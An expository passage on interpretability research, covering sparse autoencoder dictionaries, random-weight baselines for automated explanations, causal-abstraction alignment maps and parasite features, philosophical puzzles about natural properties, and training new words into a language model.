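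The rule can also favour combinations that seem unnecessary. If the three colours and three shapes are equally common and independent, the six separate entries take 5.5 bits per object and the nine combinations take 4.5, so the shortest lists use "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". This happens because the calculation treats each entry as independent, even though an object with one colour can't have another. A code that used this fact would need about 3.2 bits with either dictionary, and the six-entry dictionary would be favoured only because it has three fewer rows.

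### Features with holes

Sometimes a broad feature remains but stops responding to some of its cases, which researchers call absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 entries, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 entries, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own entry. The accurate question for the broad feature was now something like "Is this a female word other than 'Lily'?"

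Choosing the shortest description doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal, and a quarter of these mention a bird. If the entries are "animal" and "bird", and both are active for birds, they take 1.01 bits per text. If they are "animal other than a bird" and "bird", they take 0.90. So an ordinary SAE has a shorter description when its "animal" entry excludes birds.

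Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging the entries in a tree. The list would mention "bird" only if "animal" is active, which shortens the description to 0.88 bits and leaves the "animal" entry intact. In this case the shortest description is also the more natural one, but only because the coding scheme reflects that birds are animals.

Bussmann and colleagues pursue a similar aim by training several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations without the later entries, so its feature for female words has to cover "Lily" rather than rely on a specialised entry. On Gemma 2, these dictionaries had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs and did better on tests such as removing a chosen concept from the model. With the same number of active entries, they reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately, so more useful features may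 come with somewhat worse compression.

### Features that people can understand separately

If we allow any method of decoding, we can use far fewer bits than any of these descriptions by sending the text itself, at 15.6 bits per token, along with GPT-2. The friend can then run the network to get every activation exactly. GPT-2 takes two billion bits, which adds less than 7 bits per token when spread over 300 million tokens, so the total is about 22 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE. But this description, like the question about unit 4,312, only refers back to the network.

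Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second condition, which they call independent additivity. People should be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several active features should be roughly the sum of their individual explanations:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + ….

For instance, somebody who understands "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" can understand "big blue bouncy ball". Without this condition, a person might have to learn how the features interact, and 25,000 features form over 312 million pairs.

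This condition excludes sending the text with GPT-2, because the network doesn't compute its activations by adding up a separate contribution from each token. It allows the table of all possible texts, where only one entry is ever active and there is nothing to add, but the table is too long to meet the other condition. Each condition therefore rules out an empty explanation that the other allows.

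Even together, they don't guarantee that people will understand the features. In the GPT-2 example, Ayonrinde and colleagues count the raw activations as independently additive because each number makes its own contribution to the total. But elsewhere in the paper, they argue that raw activations are too entangled to interpret.

Breaking features into smaller parts can also make them less clear. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, and it divided an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts are more general, so a reader who saw only them couldn't tell Einstein from Max Planck. Most people would also find "Einstein" easier to understand.

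The bit count also leaves out the effort of reading. *Evaluating Explanations* measures the conciseness of an SAE's explanation by the bits needed to describe the active entries. Identifying one active entry among 25,000 takes 14.6 bits, whether the entry means "the word 'stop'" or something that takes a paragraph to explain. If a typical English explanation has 10 to 20 tokens, a person has to read 650 to 1,300 tokens to understand the 65 entries active on a single token of text.

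### Is there a best size?

Before Ayonrinde and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues tried to identify the best dictionary by measuring total information. They gave up because the measure didn't generally match their own judgement of which features were interpretable. Dictionaries with hundreds of active entries and a low reconstruction error could score better than sparser ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues' method compares only dictionaries with a similar error, which may avoid part of this problem.

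They also conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries only approximate. Leask and colleagues tested what extra entries add by comparing eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. When they inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction because the smaller dictionary lacked that information. Others made it worse because they repeated what was already there. Bussmann and colleagues reported that only a third of the entries were new when the dictionary doubled in size. Leask and colleagues doubt that any one size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several.

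The number of features doesn't always keep growing as the dictionary gets larger. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The researchers trained small networks on three parity tasks and gave them dictionaries of up to sixteen times the number of neurons. The number of features levelled off with a moderate sparsity penalty, but kept growing with a very weak one. With a very strong penalty, the features disappeared. These networks had only 64 neurons and a few simple tasks to learn, so a language model might behave differently.

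*Med-SegLens* (2026) reports a similar compromise in a model that analyses medical images. Of three dictionary sizes, the middle one best balanced accurate reconstruction with interpretable features. The smallest had broad, vague features, while the largest had fragmented ones and many entries that were never active.

A better description may need a different kind of entry rather than a different number of entries. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single entries with small blocks that switch on together. They tested this on DINOv3, a vision model, and measured the total description length, including the dictionary and the remaining error. For their main design, blocks gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs at every dictionary size they tried, usually with two to four directions per block.

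Much of the saving comes from having fewer things to list. Choosing 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block contains three directions, choosing the same 48 directions one by one out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits. In one test, Fel and colleagues also looked for the single feature that best detected each of 1,000 kinds of object, and blocks matched these human categories better than SAE entries did at every level of sparsity.

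They also found a block that responds to curves in InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. An ordinary SAE divides these curves among many entries, each for a narrow range of angles. The block covers all of them, and its internal coordinates show the angle. One question with a numerical answer, "At what angle does the curve run?", can therefore replace a long list of yes/no questions. But it doesn't fully describe the block, because only 59% of the block's variation follows a full turn of the curve. Another 18% repeats every half turn and 12% every third of a turn, and these patterns are much harder to put into words.

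## What the same tests show on networks with random weights

A random-weight baseline is the same test run on an untrained network, whose weights are random numbers and which has learned nothing about language. If a method produces convincing explanations of this network too, then its convincing explanations of a trained network are weak evidence that training taught that network anything.

### Five versions of the same network

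Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers published the weights from many stages of training, including the beginning. The paper compares five versions of each model, which differ partly in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network looks up for each token before it computes anything else.

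| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| At initialisation | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Control | New noise at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

For the two randomised versions, the researchers drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced, so the overall scale stayed the same. In the control, even two occurrences of "dog" in one sentence receive unrelated lists of numbers, so the network's input contains no information about which tokens are in the text.

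Heap and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the activations at different layers of each version. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as there were activations per token, and 32 entries could be active at once. They picked 100 features at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to generate explanations of them from example texts.

### Scoring explanations by fuzzing

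They scored the explanations with a test called fuzzing. Llama receives an explanation and some passages in which special characters mark certain tokens. The feature is active on the marked tokens in some passages and inactive on them in others, and Llama has to judge from the explanation which passages are marked correctly. For a feature that responds to "tasks", for example, a passage with "tasks" marked is correct and one with "generation" marked is not.

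Fuzzing costs much less than OpenAI's simulation method, and their scores tend to agree. Heap and colleagues report the fuzzing score as the probability that Llama rates a randomly chosen correct passage above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. In the other models, the random versions' scores were also generally much closer to the trained version's than to the control's. The same was true of standard measures of how well an SAE reconstructs the activations. The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its findings, since Heap and colleagues report similar scores in many settings but not all.

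The comparison between the trained and random versions is more informative than the comparison with the control, because both versions receive the text. The control receives noise, and any network that receives consistent information about its tokens should beat it.

### Features that respond to one token

The features in the random networks were mostly simple. Heap and colleagues list a few from each version of the largest model, with the three texts on which each was most active. One feature in the network at initialisation responded to "trainers" in all three of its texts, where the word meant people at a tennis club, simulators, and Asics shoes. A feature in a fully randomised network responded to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". These features seem to respond to the token regardless of its meaning.

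Llama's explanations often made such features sound more sophisticated than they were. Another feature in the fully randomised network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's explanation was that it responded to nouns for people or things with authority over something. The question "Does the token 'Stark' appear?" is shorter and fits all three examples better.

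That question may have very high fidelity, and anyone can understand and answer it. But it can't show what the network learned, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. So a description such as "active on token X" can be accurate, short and meaningful to people without being evidence of learning.

Some learning took place outside the network. The SAE was trained on the activations, and Llama was trained on a large amount of text. The list of tokens also comes from data, since the usual procedure gives common strings such as "trainers" their own token. The feature's explanation may therefore reflect facts about English built into these tools rather than facts the network learned.

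### Why random weights preserve tokens

A network with random weights still has something to interpret. Its weights stay fixed once they are drawn, so the same text always produces the same activations.

Suppose z is a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, and only the entry for the current token is nonzero. If the columns of a matrix D are the token embeddings, the network's input is x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

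Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The result has the same form as before, with WD in place of D. Each token still has its own direction, though a different one, and an SAE can learn it. Random directions also seldom interfere with each other, because in high dimensions they are almost perpendicular. The largest model in the experiment has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and the cosine of the angle between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 1/64.

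A real transformer does more than multiply by matrices, but each layer adds its output to the activations it received, so the original embedding remains part of the sum. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that a random network's activations can be easier to describe with a few active entries than its inputs are. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve this structure or also create it.

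Sutter and colleagues, whose theorem about causal abstraction came up earlier, also prove that if a transformer's starting weights are independent random real numbers, then with probability 1 any two different texts produce different activations at every layer before the output. An untrained transformer therefore discards no information about the text in those layers. In principle, somebody could work out from the activations whether the text mentions a year or is sarcastic, although the network does nothing to make this easier. Finding some information in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to extract it.

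### Where training does make a difference

In small models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer networks. The gap narrowed as the models grew. It may not have been large even in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, because the appendix describes the trained and random score curves as similar there too.

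Dictionary size could explain part of this. The largest model's dictionaries have 262,144 entries, about five times the number of tokens in its vocabulary and enough for each token to have its own. The smallest model's have only 32,768. Heap and colleagues likewise suggest that features become more specific, and so easier to recognise, as dictionaries grow, through the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues described. But size can't be the whole explanation. For the model with one billion weights, the researchers also tried dictionaries with only twice as many entries as activations and four entries active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse, yet their explanations scored about as well.

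The clearest difference between trained and random networks appeared in a measure that does not use the explanations. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the examples on which it was most active, calculated what share of the total activation fell on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of these shares. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits.

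In the trained networks, this entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract things that many words can express. For example, one feature in the ninth layer of the largest model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in names such as "Economic Development Authority". In the random networks, the entropy was generally lower and did not rise with depth in the same way.

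High entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning, because the control had the highest entropy of all. Its features were active on a wide assortment of tokens, and the explanations failed to predict which ones. The researchers therefore plotted each feature's entropy against its fuzzing score:

| Version | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Control | High entropy, low scores |
| Random | The higher the entropy, the lower the score |
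| Trained | A weaker version of the same trend, plus some features with high entropy and high scores |

The features with both high entropy and high scores are the best evidence here that training had an effect. Each is active on many different tokens, yet a short explanation covers them. An average over 100 features hides these cases if most of the others respond to single tokens.

Entropy can understate or overstate how abstract a feature is. A neuron that is active on "stop" only after "don't" has an entropy of 0, although it depends on context. A feature in the first layer of the trained network apparently responded to both "security" and "oz", which would give it an entropy of up to 1 bit without making it any more abstract. A token table would handle both cases better, because it would predict the feature well and the neuron badly. Researchers can easily combine the two checks by comparing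 each explanation with a token table and comparing the results with those for a random network.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models, and they tested only one family of models, with one model as explainer. Random networks may do unusually well on language because a specific word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so a feature for a rare token already looks like a feature for a concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or correspond to any one symbol. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

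### Matching a network to an algorithm

A fuzzing score measures how well an explanation predicts when a feature is active. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because changing part of the network must have the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm proposed to explain it. One might expect a network with random weights to fail this stricter test.

Sutter and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which determines whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then answers with the other name.

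In a second sentence, the person named first is the giver. If we copy the value of the intermediate step from this sentence into the algorithm's run on the mango sentence, the algorithm treats Juana as the giver and answers "Kristi". If the network uses the same algorithm, we should be able to copy some part of its activations in the same way and get the same result.

The difficulty is that nobody knows where the network stores the intermediate step, if it stores it at all. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function φ that converts a list of activations into another list of the same length. The test then works as follows:

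1. Run the network on both sentences and stop at a chosen layer.
2. Apply φ to both lists of activations.
3. Copy a fixed set of entries from the second sentence's list into the first's.
4. Apply the inverse of φ to turn the mixed list back into activations.
5. Let the network finish, and check whether it gives the answer the algorithm gives.

The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the answers agree. Since the answer is always one of two names, guessing would give about 50%. Training adjusts φ to raise this accuracy and leaves the network's own weights unchanged.

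### Why an unrestricted map always works

According to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, a map with perfect accuracy exists for any network and any algorithm, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be arranged in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
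- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already gives the right answers on the task.

The proof is similar to the one showing that every feature is phrasable. The first step is to choose φ so that each single entry of the new list has a different value for every activation pattern that can arise before copying. Any one entry then identifies the whole pattern, so the algorithm's intermediate steps can be worked out from that entry alone. Copying entries between lists produces mixed lists that don't otherwise occur. The inverse of φ is chosen to send each mixed list to a setting of the activations from which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would for that list.

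The map is in effect a lookup table that lists what the network should do after each possible intervention, and the network only has to be capable of producing every answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The construction also relies on numbers of unlimited precision. A single sixteen-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, far too few to give every text its own value.

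Training may fail to find such a map even when a proof shows that it exists. In one experiment, a small network compared four inputs, and the proposed algorithm stored the first one as its intermediate step. With 1.28 million training examples, the map's accuracy stayed near 50%, even on those examples. With only 1,000, the map got over 99% of the training examples right, presumably because it could memorise that many.

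### Perfect accuracy without training

For the sentences about givers, Sutter and colleagues could train a map even when the network was random. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and made φ a neural network with up to eight layers. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem doesn't predict this, because it assumes that the network can already do the task, and an untrained network can't. The researchers could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

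So the accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the algorithm. The random network keeps the information about who gives the mango, since different texts have different activations. The map can learn to find this information and then set the activations so that the right name comes out. In that case, the map does the computation that the test was supposed to detect in the network.

In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to use a known algorithm. Let A, B and C each be true when a particular pair of inputs is equal. A network can compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" or "B and (A or C)", which always gives the same result. This network was trained to carry out the first calculation internally. In its second layer, linear maps gave the first algorithm nearly perfect accuracy and the second only about 75%. With more complicated maps, the difference almost disappeared.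 Although the more complicated maps were better at matching algorithms, they were worse at identifying the one the network used.

### Simpler maps and unfamiliar names

Despite the results for random networks, a match can still be informative if we consider how complex the map is. Sutter and colleagues followed the model with 410 million weights through training. It began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with eight layers had nearly perfect accuracy throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

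Training therefore makes the relevant information easier to find and change, but reporting only that an eight-layer map reached 100% accuracy would hide this. A better report would give the accuracy for maps of several sizes, as the curves for logical formulas did for several lengths. However, there is no agreed way to weigh a map's accuracy against its size. The researchers are inclined to trust the linear maps here, but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even they may have learned part of the task themselves.

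In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in training. When the test names were different, even complicated maps failed on the random network. On the trained network, the complicated map was still perfect and the linear map was fairly accurate. The map for the random network had apparently learned how to handle particular names, while the trained network represented the giver in a way that worked for any name.

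This is encouraging for tests of this kind, because demanding new examples separated the trained network from the random one without any restriction to linear maps. When we test whether a question fits a neuron on new texts, it likewise matters how those texts differ from the ones used to write the question. A list of tokens may do well on new sentences made from the same words but fail when the words are new.

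### Spurious matches with linear maps

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't rule out false matches either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a trained model. English verbs agree with their subject in number, so a competent model continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The men next to the counter" with "are". The subject's gender doesn't affect the verb. If we add a unit that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but has no connections to the rest of the network, the model behaves exactly as before.

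Suppose the activations also contain a number that controls the verb. It is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, and the model writes "are" when it is positive. For "man", gender and number are then −1 and −0.5, and for "woman" they are +1 and −0.5. A linear map can replace these two values with their sum and their difference:

| | Gender | Number | Sum | Gender minus number | Verb |
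|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Woman | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | is |
| Man, with the sum copied from "woman" | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The model writes "is" after both "woman" and "man", but copying the sum from "woman" to "man" changes the verb to "are". This intervention makes the model seem to have a feature that gives feminine subjects plural verbs, because the map combines one direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that changes the output. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

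They prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if both directions exist and the activations are well enough separated along them. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. They then found the nonsensical link between gender and verb number in the trained one-billion-weight Pythia model. Pure rotations had some effect there, and rotations followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates had a strong effect across layers.

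Nobody would seriously propose that feature, so finding it does little harm. A second case is more worrying because the proposed feature is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of such problems correctly, and an existing benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that a model might use a carrying step. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't reliably produce this change, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

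The researchers moved the activations around in the two coordinates they had found and recorded how the answer changed. One direction separated problems with a carry from problems without one, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. Both kinds of problem lay in a region where the answer didn't change. By contrast, in the same test on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

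Removing the two coordinates lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The two coordinates may therefore matter slightly, but addition hardly depends on them. This isn't conclusive, since a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Stronger evidence is that the researchers could also use the carrying direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carrying step would not do.

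Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that Llama has no carrying step, since it could represent one in a way that linear maps miss. They also admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a network are causally unrelated. In an earlier dispute, Makelov and colleagues (2024) described similar "interpretability illusions" that used a direction with no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction doesn't by itself make an intervention misleading. Parasite features are a broader class than these illusions, because the direction that distinguishes the inputs may have a use elsewhere in the model.

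### Questions read the text, maps change the network

Unrestricted questions and unrestricted maps have the same weakness, since both can store the required answers one by one, but they go wrong in different ways. A question is answered from the text, without involving the network. If "Does the token 'Stark' appear?" agrees with a feature on every text, it describes the feature correctly, even in a random network. Even the list of a million texts correctly describes what the feature does on those texts. But it would be a mistake to conclude from such a description that the network learned the feature.

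An alignment map reads the activations, changes them and puts them back, so it can produce behaviour that the network never shows on any text, as when "man" received a plural verb. The intervention's measured effect is real, but the network may not use the proposed algorithm when it runs normally. An unrestricted map can therefore be misleading about how the network works, as well as uninformative in the way an unrestricted question can be.

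Researchers can make the same error when they use a question to justify an intervention. If a direction separates texts about food from texts about films, and pushing the activations along it makes reviews more positive, it doesn't follow that the model writes more positive reviews because they are about films. Sutter and colleagues suggest that SAE features could mislead in the same way if one dictionary entry combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated one that affects the output.

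### Random answers instead of random weights

Heap and colleagues took their check from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a classifier relies on. Another earlier check of this kind came from work on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can succeed by memorising the answer for each word, whatever the network has learned.

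In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the probe to predict the labels. The labels are arbitrary, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe is more trustworthy if it does well on parts of speech and badly on the random labels. Sutter and colleagues see their findings as a return of the same problem, and note that Arora and colleagues had already applied control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024. The link between gender and verb number is much like a control task, because it tests the method on a pattern we would not expect the model to follow.

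The random-weights baseline measures how much a method finds in a network that has learned nothing, and the random-answers baseline measures how much it can fit when there is nothing to find. Both could be used to test a method for writing questions. For the second, one could shuffle a feature's yes and no values among 10,000 texts and search for the question that fits them best. If the feature is yes on half the texts and there are 1,000 unrelated candidate questions, the best of them should agree with the shuffled values on about 51.6% of the texts. If questions could list any set of texts, the best one would agree on all 10,000.

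## Giving a long description a short name

We can shorten any question by inventing a word for it. A program can check the list of a million texts, but a person can learn almost nothing from it. If "blorp" means "identical to one of these texts", then "Is this text blorp?" has four words, like "Is this text sarcastic?", and always has the same answer as the question that lists all million texts. We can do this for any feature. There are 456,976 strings of four letters, enough to give each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons its own name.

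A language doesn't have enough short names for all yes/no functions, but any particular function can be given one. Shortness by itself therefore doesn't exclude any particular function. So if the real limit applies to "short questions that mean something to a person", it depends on what makes a question meaningful.

We could count a word's definition towards the length of a description that uses it. For "blorp", that would add a million texts. But we would also have to count the definition of "sarcastic", and nobody knows a short one. If we exempt familiar words, we need a reason for treating them as basic.

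### Grue and bleen

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle that shows how hard it is to find such a reason. An object is "grue" if somebody observes it before a chosen date, such as the start of 2050, and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. An object is "bleen" if somebody observes it before that date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green.

Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first predicts that emeralds dug up in 2051 will be green, and the second that they will be blue. Everyone expects green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

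It is tempting to answer that "green" is simple, while "grue" is two colours stuck together with a date. But this depends on which words we start from:

| Observed before 2050? | In our words | In the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Green | Grue |
| Yes | Blue | Bleen |
| No | Green | Bleen |
| No | Blue | Grue |

To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", an object is green if it is grue and somebody observes it before 2050, or if it is bleen and nobody does. For that person, "green" is the word that needs a date and an "or". If we consider only green and blue objects, and let `observed` mean "observed before 2050", the two definitions as lines of code are

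`grue = (green == observed)`

`green = (grue == observed)`

The definitions have the same form, so we can't use their length to tell which word is basic. The invariance theorem doesn't help either, because it lets description lengths in two languages differ by a constant that can be larger than the length of a whole short question.

The same problem arises for explanations of neurons. If "Does this text mention a year?" fits a neuron on every text tested, so does "Is this a tested text that mentions a year, or an untested text that doesn't?" The second question is shorter in a suitably chosen vocabulary.

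Goodman's own answer was that we should extend what he called entrenched words to new cases in preference to their rivals. A word becomes entrenched when people rely on it in predictions that come true. They have done so a great many times with "green", while hardly anyone has relied on "grue". On this view, whether a question is gerrymandered depends on its history, and "blorp" is gerrymandered because nobody has ever predicted anything with it.

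That standard puts new words at a disadvantage, since even a good one has no history at first. It also leaves open whose history counts. A feature inside a language model may have contributed to billions of successful next-token predictions before any person noticed it.

Richard Swinburne proposed a different test, based on the fact that a person can see that something is green without knowing the date, but has to know the date to tell whether it is grue. This is close to asking whether a question can be answered from the text alone. The test would exclude the question about tested and untested texts, because nothing in a text shows whether a researcher has used it, but it wouldn't exclude "blorp", which a program can check from the text.

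### Natural properties

David Lewis thought that the difference between green and grue lies in the world rather than in our habits. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counts any class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property. Any two things share infinitely many properties in this sense and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing one doesn't make them alike.

The same is true of yes/no functions on texts. The nine two-word texts made from "cat", "dog" and "red" have 2^9 = 512 such functions. Any two of the texts get the same answer from exactly 256 of them. By that count, "red cat" is no more similar to "red dog" than to "dog dog". Some pairs of texts can be more similar than others only if some functions matter more than others.

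Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property really do resemble each other, and these are the properties that help explain what causes what. Naturalness comes in degrees. Being metallic is less natural than having a certain electric charge, but far more natural than being grue.

Lewis also used naturalness to explain how words and thoughts get their meaning. One of his examples is "quaddition", which matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever either number exceeds some large bound. Every sum a person has ever calculated may fit both. Lewis held that the person still means addition, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and so a less eligible thing to mean.

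When we describe people, it is sensible to assume by default that the most natural description is true, but this assumption can be wrong about a network. "It computes parity" is the most natural description of the small transformer trained on that task, but it is false because the network often fails on longer inputs. Researchers can use naturalness to decide which explanation to try first, but not to determine whether it is true.

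If Goodman is right, a feature that no human word fits is gerrymandered until people start to use it successfully, whereas if Lewis is right, it may already be perfectly natural. OpenAI raised the possibility that some neurons represent natural features we have no words for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that those who use "natural" in this sense consider naturalness objective, and that an unnatural property need not be one that people made up.

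Lewis's view has a practical drawback because it gives us no way to measure how natural a property is, whereas we can at least observe entrenchment. He considers several theories of what makes a property natural, including one that accepts naturalness as a basic fact without analysing it. We can't measure naturalness by counting disjunctions, because the count depends on which properties we take as basic.

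### Why people might want new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that people will need new words for the machines' concepts. They concede that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one, but reply that such a description is a poor tool. Without the word "house", people would have to describe houses every time, and could hardly form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

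They don't think every name is useful. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, and a word like "thing" applies to nearly everything. Useful words fall in between. "Blorp" is too narrow because it applies only to the texts on its list.

A new word can also prevent a misunderstanding. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activation followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the unit probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out. The new label helps because people haven't already used it to mean something else. But Hewitt and colleagues also say that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

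### Training a new word

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and lets the model learn what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested it in detail on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. It works as follows:

1. Add a new token and give it the embedding of an existing, neutral word, such as "accurate" or "single".
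2. Collect questions and add a request to each, such as "Give me a blorp answer", with the new token in place of "blorp".
3. Pair each request with an answer that shows the desired quality and with one that the model would normally give.
4. Adjust the new embedding to make the first answer more likely, both in absolute terms and compared with the second.

Training changes only the word's embedding, so everything the model learns about the word has to fit into that embedding. The model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

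The researchers trained words for seven simple qualities, using 700 questions with three answers each, and tested them on 100 other questions. They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training answers:

(result with the word − usual result) / (training answers − usual result).

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A score of 98% therefore means an average of about two sentences.

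Next they asked Gemma what the new words meant. In one version, they asked for a list of synonyms. In another, Gemma answered twelve open questions, such as what characterises answers of this kind, and a larger model condensed its replies into one description. To check these reports, they replaced the new word in the prompt with a synonym or the description and measured its effect on Gemma's answers.

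| Quality of the answers | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

So a model can often put into English what it has learned about a word, although its training contained no definitions. But a description can score well without explaining the meaning well. The description for wrong answers calls for things like a random word or string of characters. It scores 127% because it produces answers even more wrong than those in the training data, but a person who read it would expect gibberish rather than mistakes.

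Gemma's synonyms are stranger. For the word for frequent use of "like", they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For the word for short answers, they were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Training had started the first word from the embedding of "single" and the second from that of "accurate", so the synonyms may partly reflect those starting points.

In an earlier, informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it seems unrelated to brevity for people but consistently affects models. They didn't test it on people, and some might well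 guess that a "lack answer" is a brief one.

These seven qualities already have English names, and so do the five more complex ones they tested, such as a tendency to bring up islands. For four of those five, the new word worked about as well as the English description it replaced. The word "likely" was a harder case. They trained it on answers that have a higher probability under Gemini than a reference answer does. People can understand that definition but can't apply it without running Gemini, so it resembles the question about unit 4,312. Gemma still learned the word, and produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with it, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. For short answers, the examples worked better, with 92% against 74%.

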